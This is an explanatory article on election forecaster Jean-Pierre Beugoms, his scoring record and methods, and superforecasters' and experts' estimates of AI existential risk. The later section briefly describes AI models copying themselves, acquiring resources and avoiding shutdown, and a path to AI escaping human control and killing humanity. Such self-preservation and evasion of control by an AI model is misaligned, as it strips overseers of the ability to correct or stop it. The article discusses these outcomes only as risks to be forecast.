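# Jean-Pierre Beugoms: Forecasting Method and the Superforecaster View of AI Risk

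## Beugoms's career and forecasting record

Jean-Pierre Beugoms is a military historian and professional forecaster, best known for forecasting elections. He was one of the first superforecasters, a title the Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania gave to the most accurate forecasters on its scored questions. In November 2015 he made Donald Trump the favorite for the Republican presidential nomination, while most commentators were dismissing Trump's chances. Researchers have since asked superforecasters, as a group, how much danger artificial intelligence (AI) poses to humanity. How much weight their answers deserve depends partly on what kind of skill earned them the title.

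### From military history to forecasting

Beugoms trained as a historian at Temple University. His doctoral dissertation, *The Logistics of the United States Army, 1812–1821* (2018), is about the officers who bought and moved supplies for the army during and after the War of 1812. The supply system failed badly in that war, and historians blame it for the failed conquest of Canada. Beugoms studied how the quartermasters kept it running, and how they and sympathetic civilians reformed it afterward. He argues that the professional American officer corps began there, decades earlier than historians had long thought.

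Grant (2021), in *Think Again*, a popular book on changing one's mind, stresses that Beugoms came to election forecasting without a background in polling or statistics. He started it as a hobby. In an interview with Good Judgment, which now employs him, Beugoms recalled a family story about his grandfather, who followed the Second World War for the government of Haiti and predicted the quick German victory over French and British forces in 1940. He also recalled his own correct predictions about the 1991 Gulf War and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but he gave all of these accounts from memory, long after the events.

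Beugoms became more systematic after the 1994 midterm elections. Republicans had taken Congress, and nearly every pundit dismissed President Bill Clinton's chances of re-election. Beugoms, who had just read Allan Lichtman's *Keys to the White House*, thought Clinton's position was much stronger. Clinton won in 1996. Beugoms started recording pundits' predictions and comparing them with his own, openly aiming to show that he was better.

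### How the tournament worked

A private notebook is weak evidence of forecasting skill because its owner chooses the questions and scores the answers. In a forecasting tournament, someone else does both. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate forecasts of world events. In *Superforecasting*, Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) put the total at more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the University of Pennsylvania's team, the Good Judgment Project.

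In Tetlock's earlier research, professionals forecasting political events up to five years ahead often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the tournament partly as a test of whether forecasting skill exists, since skeptics attributed successful political predictions to luck.

Each question had a deadline and an outcome anyone could verify. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Participants answered with a probability from 0% to 100% and could revise it until the question closed. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, though some lasted only days and others more than a year (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

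The organizers then calculated a Brier score, which is the squared distance between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. Take a question with two possible outcomes. Let p be the probability that the forecaster gave to the event, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is

B = (p − o)² + [(1 − p) − (1 − o)]² = 2(p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not, so a confident mistake raises the score sharply. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can score 0.5 every time by always saying 50%.

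Many researchers use only the first half of the Brier formula, which halves every score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* uses that version, in which always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. A published Brier score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which version it uses.

Forecasters cannot expect to gain by misstating their beliefs. If a forecaster thinks the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. Exaggerating for effect and hedging to look safe both make the expected score worse.

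The project averaged these scores over the days a question was open, and then over questions, so being right early counted for more than being right only at the end. A forecaster who said 50% for the first half of the time a question was open and 90% for the rest would score 0.26 if the event occurred, while one who said 90% from the first day would score 0.02.

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in similar past cases. If presidents seeking re-election in comparable countries have won nine times out of ten, 90% is a sensible starting estimate. The hard part is deciding which cases are similar, and *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a teaching text on forecasting, warns that arbitrary choices here let a forecaster's biases back in. Updating means changing a probability when new evidence arrives. Mellers, Stone and their co-authors found that forecasters who updated often tended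 to be more accurate, as did those who were more open-minded, knew more about politics, or spent longer thinking before their first forecast.

Beugoms departed from a base rate in one of his early successes. Grant reports that he correctly predicted the defeat of a sitting president in Senegal, where history strongly favored incumbents and other forecasters expected the president to win decisively. Grant does not give Beugoms's probability, so it is unclear how far he moved from the historical average or how much the forecast improved his score.

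### The first tournament year

Beugoms heard about the Good Judgment Project from the blog of the election statistician Nate Silver and signed up partway through the first year, which ran from September 2011 to April 2012. The organizers gave him the average score on questions that had already closed, which placed him around the middle of a group of about 270. He told Good Judgment that he climbed from there to second place.

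The average scores were a handicap for a good forecaster because they pulled his total toward the middle of the field, so he had to do very well on the remaining questions to finish second. But he also answered fewer questions than someone who had been there from the start, which gave luck more influence over his result.

His figure of 270 is also rather high. Mellers and colleagues report that the project began the year with 1,593 forecasters in nine experimental groups, an average of 177 per group, plus 653 prediction-market traders. His group may have been larger than most, or it may have grown as others joined late. The discrepancy casts little doubt on his standing, because the next step of his account closely fits the published design. At the end of the year, the project put the five best performers from each experimental condition, 60 people in all, into five teams of 12. Beugoms joined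 one of these teams.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the top performers stayed accurate for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. With more than two thousand participants, some were bound to do well by chance, but the 60 who reached the top did not fall back toward the average in the second year, as they would have if they had only been lucky. That year, superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.25 on forecasts made during a question's first week, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone. In the last week, the averages were 0.07 and 0.26.

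These averages are good evidence that the selection identified skill, but teamwork may also explain some of the superforecasters' accuracy. They had moved into teams of unusually capable people, and working in teams improved accuracy among ordinary participants too. The averages also do not measure how much any one member contributed to the group's success.

Beugoms gives his teammates much of the credit. He names Sandy Sillman and Tim Minto, who ranked first in the tournament's first and third years, and says he could not have improved as he did by forecasting alone. Years later he still doubted that he could even maintain his "current level of performance" without other superforecasters' criticism. He said that reading their reasoning had often rescued his Brier score. A forecast under his name may therefore owe a good deal to other forecasters.

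### Professional forecasting and the elections

In the fall of 2015 the project's commercial spinoff, Good Judgment Inc, invited Beugoms to become a professional superforecaster. The company sells forecasts to clients including multinational banks, government agencies and sports teams, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. It also runs Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can compete. The main attraction for Beugoms was the wider range of questions. He had been frustrated that the IARPA tournament left out US elections and domestic policy, the subjects he enjoyed most.

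His forecast on the British referendum of June 2016 shows how the scoring can reward caution. Grant writes that Beugoms kept the chance of a vote to leave the European Union at around 50% when most of his competitors thought it had little chance. Britain voted to leave. A steady 50% would have earned him 0.5, comfortably better than the 1.125 of a forecaster who gave Leave 25%. It was a good forecast relative to the field, but anyone who assigned 50% to each outcome would have received the same 0.5, whichever way Britain voted.

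Beugoms did worse on the UK general election of December 2019. In late August he thought that the Conservatives had a decent chance of a majority and that Labour's position on Brexit would hurt it more than expected. Few others agreed. He soon abandoned this view, but the Conservatives won a majority. He told Good Judgment that his understanding of the election had been superficial and that he had relied on the polls to compensate. For instance, he knew little about opinion on Brexit in the marginal seats.

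*Citizen forecasting 2019* (Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck, 2019) offered other evidence. It used which party people expected to win, instead of how they intended to vote, and forecast 360 seats for the Conservatives, who won 365. Beugoms would probably have had a better score if he had trusted his first idea, but it is less clear that he should have. By his own account he did not know enough to defend it, and sticking to every unpopular hunch will hurt a forecaster's score far more often than it helps.

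In the 2020 US elections, he gave his highest probability to the Democrats winning the presidency, the Senate and the House together, which they did. He also reports correctly forecasting turnout, campaign spending, and when Trump would "concede" and leave office. Shortly before the vote, Good Judgment's professionals held a pre-mortem, an exercise in which forecasters imagine that their forecast has failed and look for the reasons. Beugoms did not change his forecasts afterwards. He thought Joe Biden could lose only if officials suppressed votes in several battleground states or overturned results.

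That seems too confident, even though Biden won. Beugoms noted that about 66,000 more Trump voters in the right states would have changed the Electoral College result. An ordinary error in estimating turnout could have been that large, even without any suppression.

He was more self-critical about his House forecast. The Democrats kept control, as he had predicted, but with a majority so thin that Republicans needed a net gain of only five seats to win the chamber at the next midterms. Beugoms said he should have been more cautious, because Republican turnout was always likely to be much higher than in 2018. A more cautious forecast would have worsened his score. Lower scores are better, and a 90% forecast of Democratic control earns 0.02, while a 70% forecast earns 0.18. He was judging whether the evidence had justified his confidence, which a single correct forecast cannot establish.

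Beugoms correctly predicted that Democrats would win both of Georgia's Senate runoffs in January 2021. He judged from the November results that Raphael Warnock was a slight favorite and that Jon Ossoff had about an even chance. Polls and early voting then persuaded him that Democratic turnout would hold up, and the issue of $2,000 relief checks convinced him that both would win. By his account, pundits and prediction-market traders had mostly dismissed a double win.

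### How good is the evidence?

Most of this comes from parties with an interest in the story. Good Judgment sells forecasts and was interviewing one of its own forecasters, although it asked about a failure and Beugoms answered candidly. Grant also has ties to the people involved. He calls Tetlock a colleague, drew on two interviews with Beugoms in 2019, and later joined Good Judgment in promoting its forecasting contest *Think Again with Adam Grant*, which was tied to the book.

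In March 2016, a competitor on Good Judgment Open identified Beugoms as a superforecaster from the IARPA tournaments in the IBTimes UK article *Just-world bias has twisted media coverage of the Donald Trump campaign*. The article also reported his forecast on Trump's nomination, months before the result. This is the best-documented item in his election record because someone else published the number and the date in advance.

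Grant goes much further when he suggests that Beugoms "might be the world's best election forecaster." His endnotes give no source for the ranking. Checking it would require scores for Beugoms and rival forecasters on the same full set of election questions, and neither Grant nor the Good Judgment interview supplies them. The page for Good Judgment Open's *Who will win the Republican Party nomination for the US presidential election?* (2015) lists 3,092 forecasters and their combined forecast, but no individual scores. For most of the other elections, even Beugoms's probabilities are missing. "Highest probability" on a question with several possible answers could mean 80% or 35%, which would produce very different Brier scores.

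A score sheet might not be enough to show skill. If 270 people called five two-way races by tossing coins, about eight would get all five right. US presidential elections come only once every four years, and Grimmer, Knox and Westwood calculate that even in the best case, it would take decades to learn whether probabilistic forecasts of them beat random guessing, and millennia to learn which methods are more accurate. Beugoms also forecasts congressional and foreign elections, which supply more cases, but the same researchers doubt that success in other contests is strong evidence of skill in presidential ones.

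His tournament results are more reliable. The project closed 85 questions in its first year, scored everyone by the same rule, and tested its top group again the following year. But those questions covered geopolitics and economics abroad, and none concerned an American election.

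## How Beugoms forecasts, and the 2016 Trump case

The IARPA tournament had left out American elections, but Good Judgment Open included them. On 17 November 2015 it opened a question on who would win the Republican presidential nomination, with six named candidates and "none of the above" as the possible answers. The next day Beugoms put Donald Trump's chances at 68%.

### From 2% to 68%

Grant writes in the third chapter of *Think Again* (February 2021) that Beugoms had initially given Trump a 2% chance, when Trump first declared his candidacy. Trump's rise in the August polls led Beugoms to question that number, and by mid-September he put Trump's chance above 50%.

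Nate Silver, the statistician behind the website FiveThirtyEight, also gave Trump low odds at first. Fortune (2016) reports that his first estimate was 2% and that his estimate in early January was 12% or 13%. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, reports 5% for September, and Grant reports 6% at the time of Beugoms's forecast.

| | Beugoms | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| Start of Trump's campaign | 2% | 2% |
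| September 2015 | above 50% | 5% |
| November 2015 | 68% | 6% |
| Early January 2016 | unknown | 12% or 13% |

Beugoms therefore had no better first impression of Trump than Silver did. He changed his mind sooner and much further.

In odds, 2% is 1 to 49, and 68% is about 2 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, meaning how much more likely the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. To justify the move from 2% to 68%, the news of those months had to be about 100 times likelier if Trump was going to win the nomination than if he wasn't. A few months of polling are rarely that informative, so the 2% was probably too low. Silver came to a similar view of his own number. Wang (2016), *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses Silver's suggestion that he should have started at 10% to 12%.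 From 11%, evidence with a strength of about 17 would have been enough to reach 68%.

### Testing the case against Trump

Beugoms listed pundits' arguments that Trump could not win, then looked for evidence against them and against his own first forecast. In Penn Today's *Penn-trained ‘Superforecasters’ Outpredict Pundits in 2016 Elections*, he said that some of the arguments were "just plain wrong", others were incomplete, and none applied to Trump. He did not publish the list there, and Grant describes only one item, but commentary from the period gives a good idea of the rest.

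One argument against Trump's chances drew on earlier Republican primaries. WHYY's *Fear not, Trump will still crash and burn in the ’16 primaries* pointed out that Rudy Giuliani had led the Republican field a year before the 2008 election, and Rick Perry had led in early autumn 2011. Neither won the nomination. Silver also compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, who had faded in the 2012 race. But Andrew Sabisky noted in his IBTimes UK article that by the winter of 2015 Trump had led for much longer than Cain or Bachmann had, with broader support in the party.

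Pundits also argued that Trump was a factional candidate who had already won over everyone he could. According to Grant, Beugoms tested this argument against the polls and found that Trump was popular across the main Republican demographic groups. That was good evidence against the claim that Trump appealed only to a narrow faction, but it only partly answered the claim that he could not gain more support. A candidate can have a third of the vote in every group and still be unacceptable to the other two thirds. WHYY's columnist reported that Trump's favorability among Republicans overall was mediocre at best.

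Polls were even less informative about the party's leaders. A journalist at Reason (2016) wrote that one of his mistakes was expecting them to block a candidate they disliked so much. The leaders did not unite behind an alternative until very late, which nobody could have known in September 2015.

Beugoms also had positive reasons for choosing Trump. In his comment on the November forecast, he listed Trump's skill at manipulating the media, his name recognition and his "winning issue", immigration. Grant contrasts this attention to hard-to-measure factors with the statisticians' attachment to polls. The contrast seems exaggerated, since in Grant's own account Beugoms found the evidence he was looking for in the polls.

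Beugoms was early to see Trump as the favorite, but not implausibly early. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* places the point when people could recognize Trump as a serious contender between July 2015 and January 2016. By January, Trump had lasted long enough for the nomination rules to favor him. Many commentators took longer. The Intercept (2016) collected their predictions, including one from 25 September 2015 that Marco Rubio would win every Republican primary. Beugoms already had Trump as the favorite by that date.

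### What one correct forecast can show

Scoring the two November forecasts is simplest if the question is "Trump or anyone else". Trump won the nomination, so the scores are

Beugoms: 2(0.68 − 1)² ≈ 0.20

Silver: 2(0.06 − 1)² ≈ 1.77

The real question had seven possible answers. Summing the squared errors on all seven would give Beugoms a score between 0.12 and 0.20, depending on how he divided the remaining 32%. Any score in that range is far better than Silver's. If Trump had lost, Beugoms would have scored 0.92 and Silver 0.01.

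None of this shows that 68% was the right number. If the evidence available that November had justified giving Trump a 30% chance, the expected scores would have been 0.71 for Beugoms and 0.54 for Silver, and Silver's forecast would have been better despite the result. Beugoms had the better number only if that evidence justified a chance above 37%, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

Trump's nomination is some evidence for Beugoms's forecast over Silver's, because Beugoms gave it about eleven times the probability that Silver did. But a forecast of 95% would have given it a higher probability still, and hardly anyone would now defend 95% as sensible for November 2015. Sabisky considered the reverse argument on the pundits' behalf, that Trump would have lost in 95 out of 100 reruns of history, and concluded that nobody could prove it right or wrong. Forecasts of the general election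 were similarly hard to test. Paul Campos, quoted on Andrew Gelman's blog (2016), pointed out that fewer than ten presidential elections had comparable polling data, too few to check what a stated 20% meant.

Philip Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that Silver's miss made him an imperfect forecaster, not a bad one. Beugoms's success should be judged with similar caution, partly because of how it became public. Sabisky's article appeared on 9 March 2016, just after Trump had dominated the Super Tuesday primaries, and more than 3,000 people eventually forecast on the question. By March, anyone looking for a forecaster who had been right the previous November was likely to find one. Beugoms's earlier tournament results are the main reason to think his success was more than luck.

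### The general election

Beugoms then got the general election wrong. According to Grant, he saw the news stories about Hillary Clinton's emails as a warning sign in the spring of 2016, and he kept forecasting a Trump win for another two months. By the summer, the thought of a Trump presidency was keeping him awake at night, and he changed his forecast to Clinton.

He later put this down to desirability bias, which means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. He had concentrated on whatever might help Clinton because he desperately wanted Trump to lose. He told Grant that the switch was a way of trying to deal with an "unpleasant forecast". He had not wanted Trump to win the nomination either, but he said that wanting to be the best forecaster had kept him from clinging to his first estimate that time. He presumably still wanted to be the best in the summer of 2016, so that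 ambition did not reliably protect him from the bias.

Kjirste Morrell, another leading forecaster, told Grant much the same about her own forecast. She knew Trump could win but did not want to think it was likely. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from people looking back on a known result. Moving to Clinton also meant moving toward the polls and most other forecasts, so someone with no preference could have made the same change. Beckwith (2016), in *What Can Data from Good Judgment Open Tell Us About the 2016 Election?*, found that forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave Trump only a 25% chance on the eve of the vote. They had cited FiveThirtyEight more than any other source.

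Good Authority's *Which election forecast was the most accurate* (2016) compared Good Judgment's crowd with prediction markets and polling models. It used the halved version of the Brier score, on which lower is better and a 50% forecast earns 0.25. Good Judgment had the best final-day score for the overall winner, at 0.56. Pavel Atanasov and Regina Joseph, who wrote the article, blamed overconfidence more than a bias toward Democrats. The *Huffington Post* model was among the most confident in Clinton, yet it had the best scores in Arizona and Iowa, two states Trump won. A consistent bias toward Democrats should have hurt its scores there too.

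Beckwith found that on nine of the 12 questions he could analyze, the human forecasters' comments were more positive when they were raising the Democrats' chances. This suggests that many of them wanted the Democrats to win, but it cannot show that this preference affected their forecasts.

The order of Beugoms's own forecasts is also less clear than Grant suggests. In the Penn Today article, Beugoms gave Clinton an 80% chance. The article is undated, but it credits the superforecasters with foreseeing Trump's dominance in the primaries, which began in February 2016. The earliest report on the election tournament listed by Good Judgment Open is from 1 February. Beugoms also said that a major terrorist attack on US soil might happen and would hurt Clinton. He would have been less likely to put it that way after 12 June, when a gunman killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub. The likeliest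 date is therefore spring 2016, the same season in which Grant says he predicted Trump.

The two accounts can both be true if Beugoms moved from Clinton to Trump and back, but Grant mentions only the move back to Clinton. They would fit more easily if the article came out later that year, after that move. The 80% figure is firmer evidence because Penn Today published it during the race, while Grant interviewed Beugoms three years later. Beugoms's final forecast is not on record, but if he had kept the 80% until election day, his score would have been 1.28, or 0.64 on Good Authority's scale, somewhat worse than the Good Judgment crowd's.

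### Rules and research

Beugoms's first piece of advice is to question assumptions that have little evidence behind them. He told Good Judgment that this is the best way to find chances to stand out from the crowd, provided the forecaster is good at weighing evidence. His clearest example is the Georgia Senate runoffs of January 2021. The usual assumption was that Democrats would stay home and Republicans would turn out, as in a typical off-cycle election. Beugoms doubted this because the Democrats had just won the state in the presidential race and Republican turnout would probably suffer without Trump on the ballot.

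He gave Penn Today a stronger version of the advice, saying "always challenge conventional wisdom". Questioning the consensus is a useful check, but always betting against it would be a poor strategy. Slate Star Codex's *Heuristics Work Until They Don't* (2017) compares the 2016 campaign with *Moneyball*, the story of baseball managers who beat the experts by trusting statistics. Applying the obvious lesson from either case to the other would have led to failure.

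Beugoms became interested in election forecasting through Allan Lichtman's *Keys to the White House*, which predicts presidential elections without polls. Lichtman's system consists of 13 true-or-false statements about matters such as the economy, scandal and the governing party's seats in the House of Representatives. If six or more are false, the party holding the White House is predicted to lose. The Republican victory in 1994 turned only one key against Bill Clinton, which helps explain why Beugoms thought pundits had dismissed Clinton's chances too soon. In September 2024 Lichtman used the system to predict that Kamala Harris would win, but Trump won. One miss does not refute the keys, just as Trump's nomination in 2016 does not prove that Beugoms's 68% was right. But the keys give no probability, so the size of Lichtman's error can't be judged from how confident the forecast was.

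Beugoms's forecast for Senegal's presidential election went against the base rate for the obvious comparison class, sitting presidents seeking re-election. Grant gives no year, but the president must be Abdoulaye Wade, who lost in March 2012. Wade was seeking a disputed third term and had fallen well short of a majority in the first round. Presidents in that position belong to a different comparison class with much worse prospects, but Grant does not say whether Beugoms reasoned this way.

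Research from the tournament strongly supports using comparison classes. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes a study in which trained forecasters, when explaining their forecasts, labeled the principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy. Kokotajlo cautions that questions with an obvious comparison class may simply be easier. Tetlock advises starting from the class and then adjusting cautiously for the details of the case.

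This seems to conflict with Beugoms's best-known successes. He was right about Trump, Senegal and Georgia because he rejected the comparison others were using. But people rarely write about correct forecasts that the incumbent would probably win, though these may account for much of a good Brier score. The famous cases show that Beugoms can recognize an exception, but not how often he wrongly expects one.

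The rule Grant values most is changing one's mind. He writes that how often forecasters updated was the single most important driver of their success, with roughly three times the predictive power of intelligence. To support the importance of updating, he cites Mellers, Stone and their co-authors, who did find that frequent updaters were more accurate. The threefold comparison matches a claim in the 2015 book *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, but that claim was about "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating and self-improvement. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind it, or an explanation of how it was measured, and found neither. Grant's figure should carry little weight, because a commitment to updating is different from how often someone updates.

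Grant reports that superforecasters updated more than four times per question, against about twice for typical competitors. Some of the benefit of updating comes from the scoring. Every day counts toward the score and the answer usually gets clearer as the deadline approaches, so anyone who keeps following the news and revising will gain. Updates also have to go in the right direction. Beugoms's revisions in 2015 improved his forecast, but his switch to Clinton in the summer of 2016 made it worse.

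Beugoms tries to guard against bad revisions by writing down, when he makes a forecast, what would change it. He told Penn Today he would lower his 80% forecast for Clinton if there were a recession, a major terrorist attack in the United States, or an Iranian breach of the nuclear deal, because each would make voters doubt the Obama administration's competence. If the interview took place in the spring, the Orlando attack soon met one of these conditions, yet by Grant's account Beugoms moved toward Clinton that summer. He told Grant he had seen the emails as a red flag, but they were not among the conditions he gave Penn Today.

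Beugoms also tells forecasters to try to disprove their own views. Grant supports this with an experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), who had people answer general-knowledge questions and rate their confidence. Writing down a reason against their answer made their confidence more realistic, but writing down a reason for it did not. The pundits' list worked in a similar way for Beugoms, because he had shared their conclusion when he gave Trump a 2% chance.

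His last rule is to distrust gut judgments and forecast only from slow, deliberate reasoning, because he has noticed that he does worse when he relies on snap judgments. Deliberation was also linked to accuracy in the tournament, though Kokotajlo quotes an average deliberation time of only 3.6 minutes. One superforecaster told him that he spent perhaps 15 minutes a day making forecasts and several hours reading and listening to the news.

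Most of these findings are correlations, and more careful people may do all of these things more often. Training is the exception, because Mellers and her colleagues assigned it at random. According to Kokotajlo, less than an hour of instruction improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The training covered comparison classes, averaging and common biases, so the result supports the general approach but doesn't show how much any one of Beugoms's rules contributes.

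### Why pundits get it wrong

Beugoms says pundits fail because they think with their gut. This fits the flat predictions that Trump could never be nominated and, to some extent, Silver's mistake. Wang, who largely agreed with Silver's own account of that mistake, wrote that Silver had gone beyond the data and had not built a real statistical model.

But it does not explain everything. The argument from Giuliani and Perry was a historical comparison that a pundit could have reached carefully. The mistake was treating Trump as the same kind of candidate. Sabisky suggested another possibility, that some commentators declared Trump's campaign finished in order to hurt it. If so, they were not really forecasting, and better reasoning would not have changed what they wrote.

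Beugoms was criticizing political commentators, who rarely have to give probabilities or have their forecasts scored. He did not extend the criticism to scientists or AI researchers, and the pundits' record on Trump is not evidence of how well those experts forecast in their own fields.

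## Superforecasters, domain experts and the risk from AI

Beugoms has no widely reported forecast about AI under his name, and he does not discuss the subject in his interview with Good Judgment. The two main studies of superforecasters' views on AI risk kept most participants anonymous, so it is unclear whether he took part, and nobody can infer his opinion from their results.

### The 2022 tournament

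The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts, who specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other threats to humanity. Participants refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams over four stages, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote an account of the AI results with the institute. The organizers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good reasoning, because they also wanted to learn whether either group could persuade the other.

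The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and those who predicted this most accurately scored highest.

The two groups' median forecasts were far apart. In the table, a catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

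| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters still took the risk from AI seriously. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among ways of reducing existential risk, both groups gave AI the largest share.

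Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to be less worried. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because predicting what colleagues think is a different skill from predicting what AI will do. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts, and superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting each other. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

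The expert group had problems too. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Specialists willing to spend months debating existential risk were probably more worried about it than most people in their fields. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote a participant, Peter McCluskey, who noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organizers, however, described some of the experts as well-published AI researchers.

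Estimates this small also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public, the institute found that asking for odds instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An institute employee guessed that the effect on the tournament's participants would be smaller.

Wording may also explain a result that Hadshar emphasizes. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labor, arrives by 2070. But the original question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later one didn't specify a cause. Superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%, and the median domain expert had also put extinction from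 all causes at 6%. The prospect of AGI may therefore have changed their views much less than it appears.

Four months of discussion changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since a forecast about 2100 was unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants gave more ordinary explanations. One remembered often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came.

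### The 2023 follow-up

To see whether closer discussion would help, the institute brought 22 people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had each put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organizers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The organizers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the two groups does not show how far apart superforecasters and AI experts are in general.

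An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years.

The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Debate explained little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and ordinary people had begun to take the danger more seriously after GPT-4 came out.

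The two groups probably didn't disagree mainly because they misunderstood each other. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and by the end each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Their disagreement also went beyond whether a few people would survive. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the median concerned participant gave 32%.

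Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory.

Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which would widen the gap to 30.3 points. If it did not, the gap would shrink to 19.2. Combining their two forecasts gives a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities, so the expected gap is

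0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

That is about one point less than before, a 5% reduction in the disagreement. Most of the convergence comes from the case in which nothing alarming happens and Yael becomes less worried. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

The skeptics' low initial forecasts limit how much they could expect any crux to change their minds. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can consistently expect at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

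Each group would learn most from seeing its own peers change their minds. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question would not change their own forecasts if that happened. The two sides disagreed about whose judgment counts as evidence, and more discussion is unlikely to settle that.

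### Slow change or a more intelligent species

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. The median skeptic put the chance at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. Their forecasts were also close on whether AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or push average well-being below 4 out of 10 within the next thousand years. The skeptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

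They disagreed about when this would happen. The concerned group put the chance of it happening before 2100 at 35%, and gave only a few percent for the centuries after. The skeptics gave 7.6% before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the rest of the thousand years. These are separate medians, so they do not add up to the skeptics' overall 30%. The agreement is also looser than it appears, because a severe fall in well-being counts the same as extinction.

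The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that machines would gain physical abilities more slowly than mental ones. They also thought society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

In making these arguments, the skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. They also distrusted theories that depend on many steps. For AI to kill everyone by 2100, someone has to build a sufficiently powerful system, it has to acquire harmful goals, people have to fail to control it, and it has to reach even the most remote populations. Any of these steps might not happen, and multiplying their probabilities makes the overall probability smaller.

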